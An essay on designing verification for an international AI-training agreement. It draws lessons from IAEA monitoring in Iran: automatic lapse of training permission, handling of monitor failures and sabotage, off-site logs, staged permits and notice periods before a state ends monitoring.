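An AI agreement could make permission to train lapse automatically when monitoring stops, so that no council would have to vote and no government would have to risk making an accusation. In Iran's case, the IAEA's board took 15 months to make a referral after finding non-compliance. The four Western governments called this "patience and prudence" in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). A data center could complete several frontier runs in that time. A state could ignore the lapse and keep training, but it would be openly in breach, and the others could respond at once.

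Ordinary equipment failures would trigger an automatic lapse. If each of the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks had one serious monitor failure every three years, an optimistic guess, there would be a failure somewhere about every 11 days. Each could halt a country's training and set off accusations of cheating. Sabotage is a worse problem. Someone other than Iran seems to have destroyed the camera at Karaj, and an automatic rule would give a rival a reason to do the same to a monitor at a data center in Texas.

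A sensible rule would treat a broken monitor differently from a refusal to repair it. If a monitor broke, the operator would switch off the affected chips, which other meters or satellites could confirm, and permission to train would lapse only if the state kept the repair team out. Leaving the chips idle would be expensive but affordable. If chips cost $30,000 each, Baker's figure, and last four years, shutting down 100,000 of them for a day wastes about $2 million. A large site would have to switch off its chips within hours of a fault, or a state could arrange a series of faults and train during them.

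If records were kept outside the inspected state, that state could not threaten to delete them, as Iran did. If the cameras had sent their recordings to Vienna as they made them, the IAEA would have kept most of the evidence it lost access to. The hourly fingerprints proposed for data centers would show that a log had been altered, but they couldn't replace one that the state had destroyed.

Keeping a full copy of the log abroad would alarm companies and armed forces, even if it was encrypted. The copy is useless in a dispute if only the host holds a key, but the log may leak if someone else has one too. The outside record could instead contain only each chip's hours of use. At one byte per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 2.4 megabytes a day. A military unit would still object, because its busy hours might reveal an operation.

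Insisting that recordings be stored outside the host country could also leave inspectors with less than Iran gave them. The cameras kept running in 2021 because Iran was allowed to hold the recordings. If Grossi had demanded that the recordings leave Iran, he might have got none. A data-center agreement should settle where the records are kept before training resumes, while the host still has a reason to make concessions.

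Staging the benefits would change the calculation in the example, where most of the value arrived with the first model. Each permission could cover one training run of limited size, with larger runs allowed after inspectors had checked the earlier ones. There should be no final stage, because a state that has received the last benefit has no further benefits to lose by withdrawing access.

The host has reason to dislike this arrangement, because it admits inspectors now in return for something the other side may withhold later. Iran describes its experience with the 2015 deal this way. In March 2021, both Tehran and the new Biden administration wanted to return to the deal but had not agreed on the order of the steps, as the Arms Control Association noted. Companies would also struggle to plan if a dispute over Taiwan could delay the next permit. Each permit should therefore cover an entire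 training run, and renewal should be automatic unless inspectors report a specific breach.

A notice period would give diplomats time to negotiate. Iran gave eight days' notice in February 2021, and in that time Grossi negotiated a compromise that kept the cameras recording. In June 2022, removal of the cameras began the day after Iran's letter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice before leaving. An AI agreement could require the same notice before a state ends monitoring, and let inspectors stay until the last day.

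A state that means to cheat can ignore a notice period, or use it to copy weights and prepare hidden sites. Its rivals would prepare too, so three months' warning might start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Stopping the departing state's training from the day it gives notice would limit the danger, but would give that state a reason to leave without warning. Letting it finish its current run under inspection, but not start another, would at least make giving notice more attractive than expelling the inspectors overnight.
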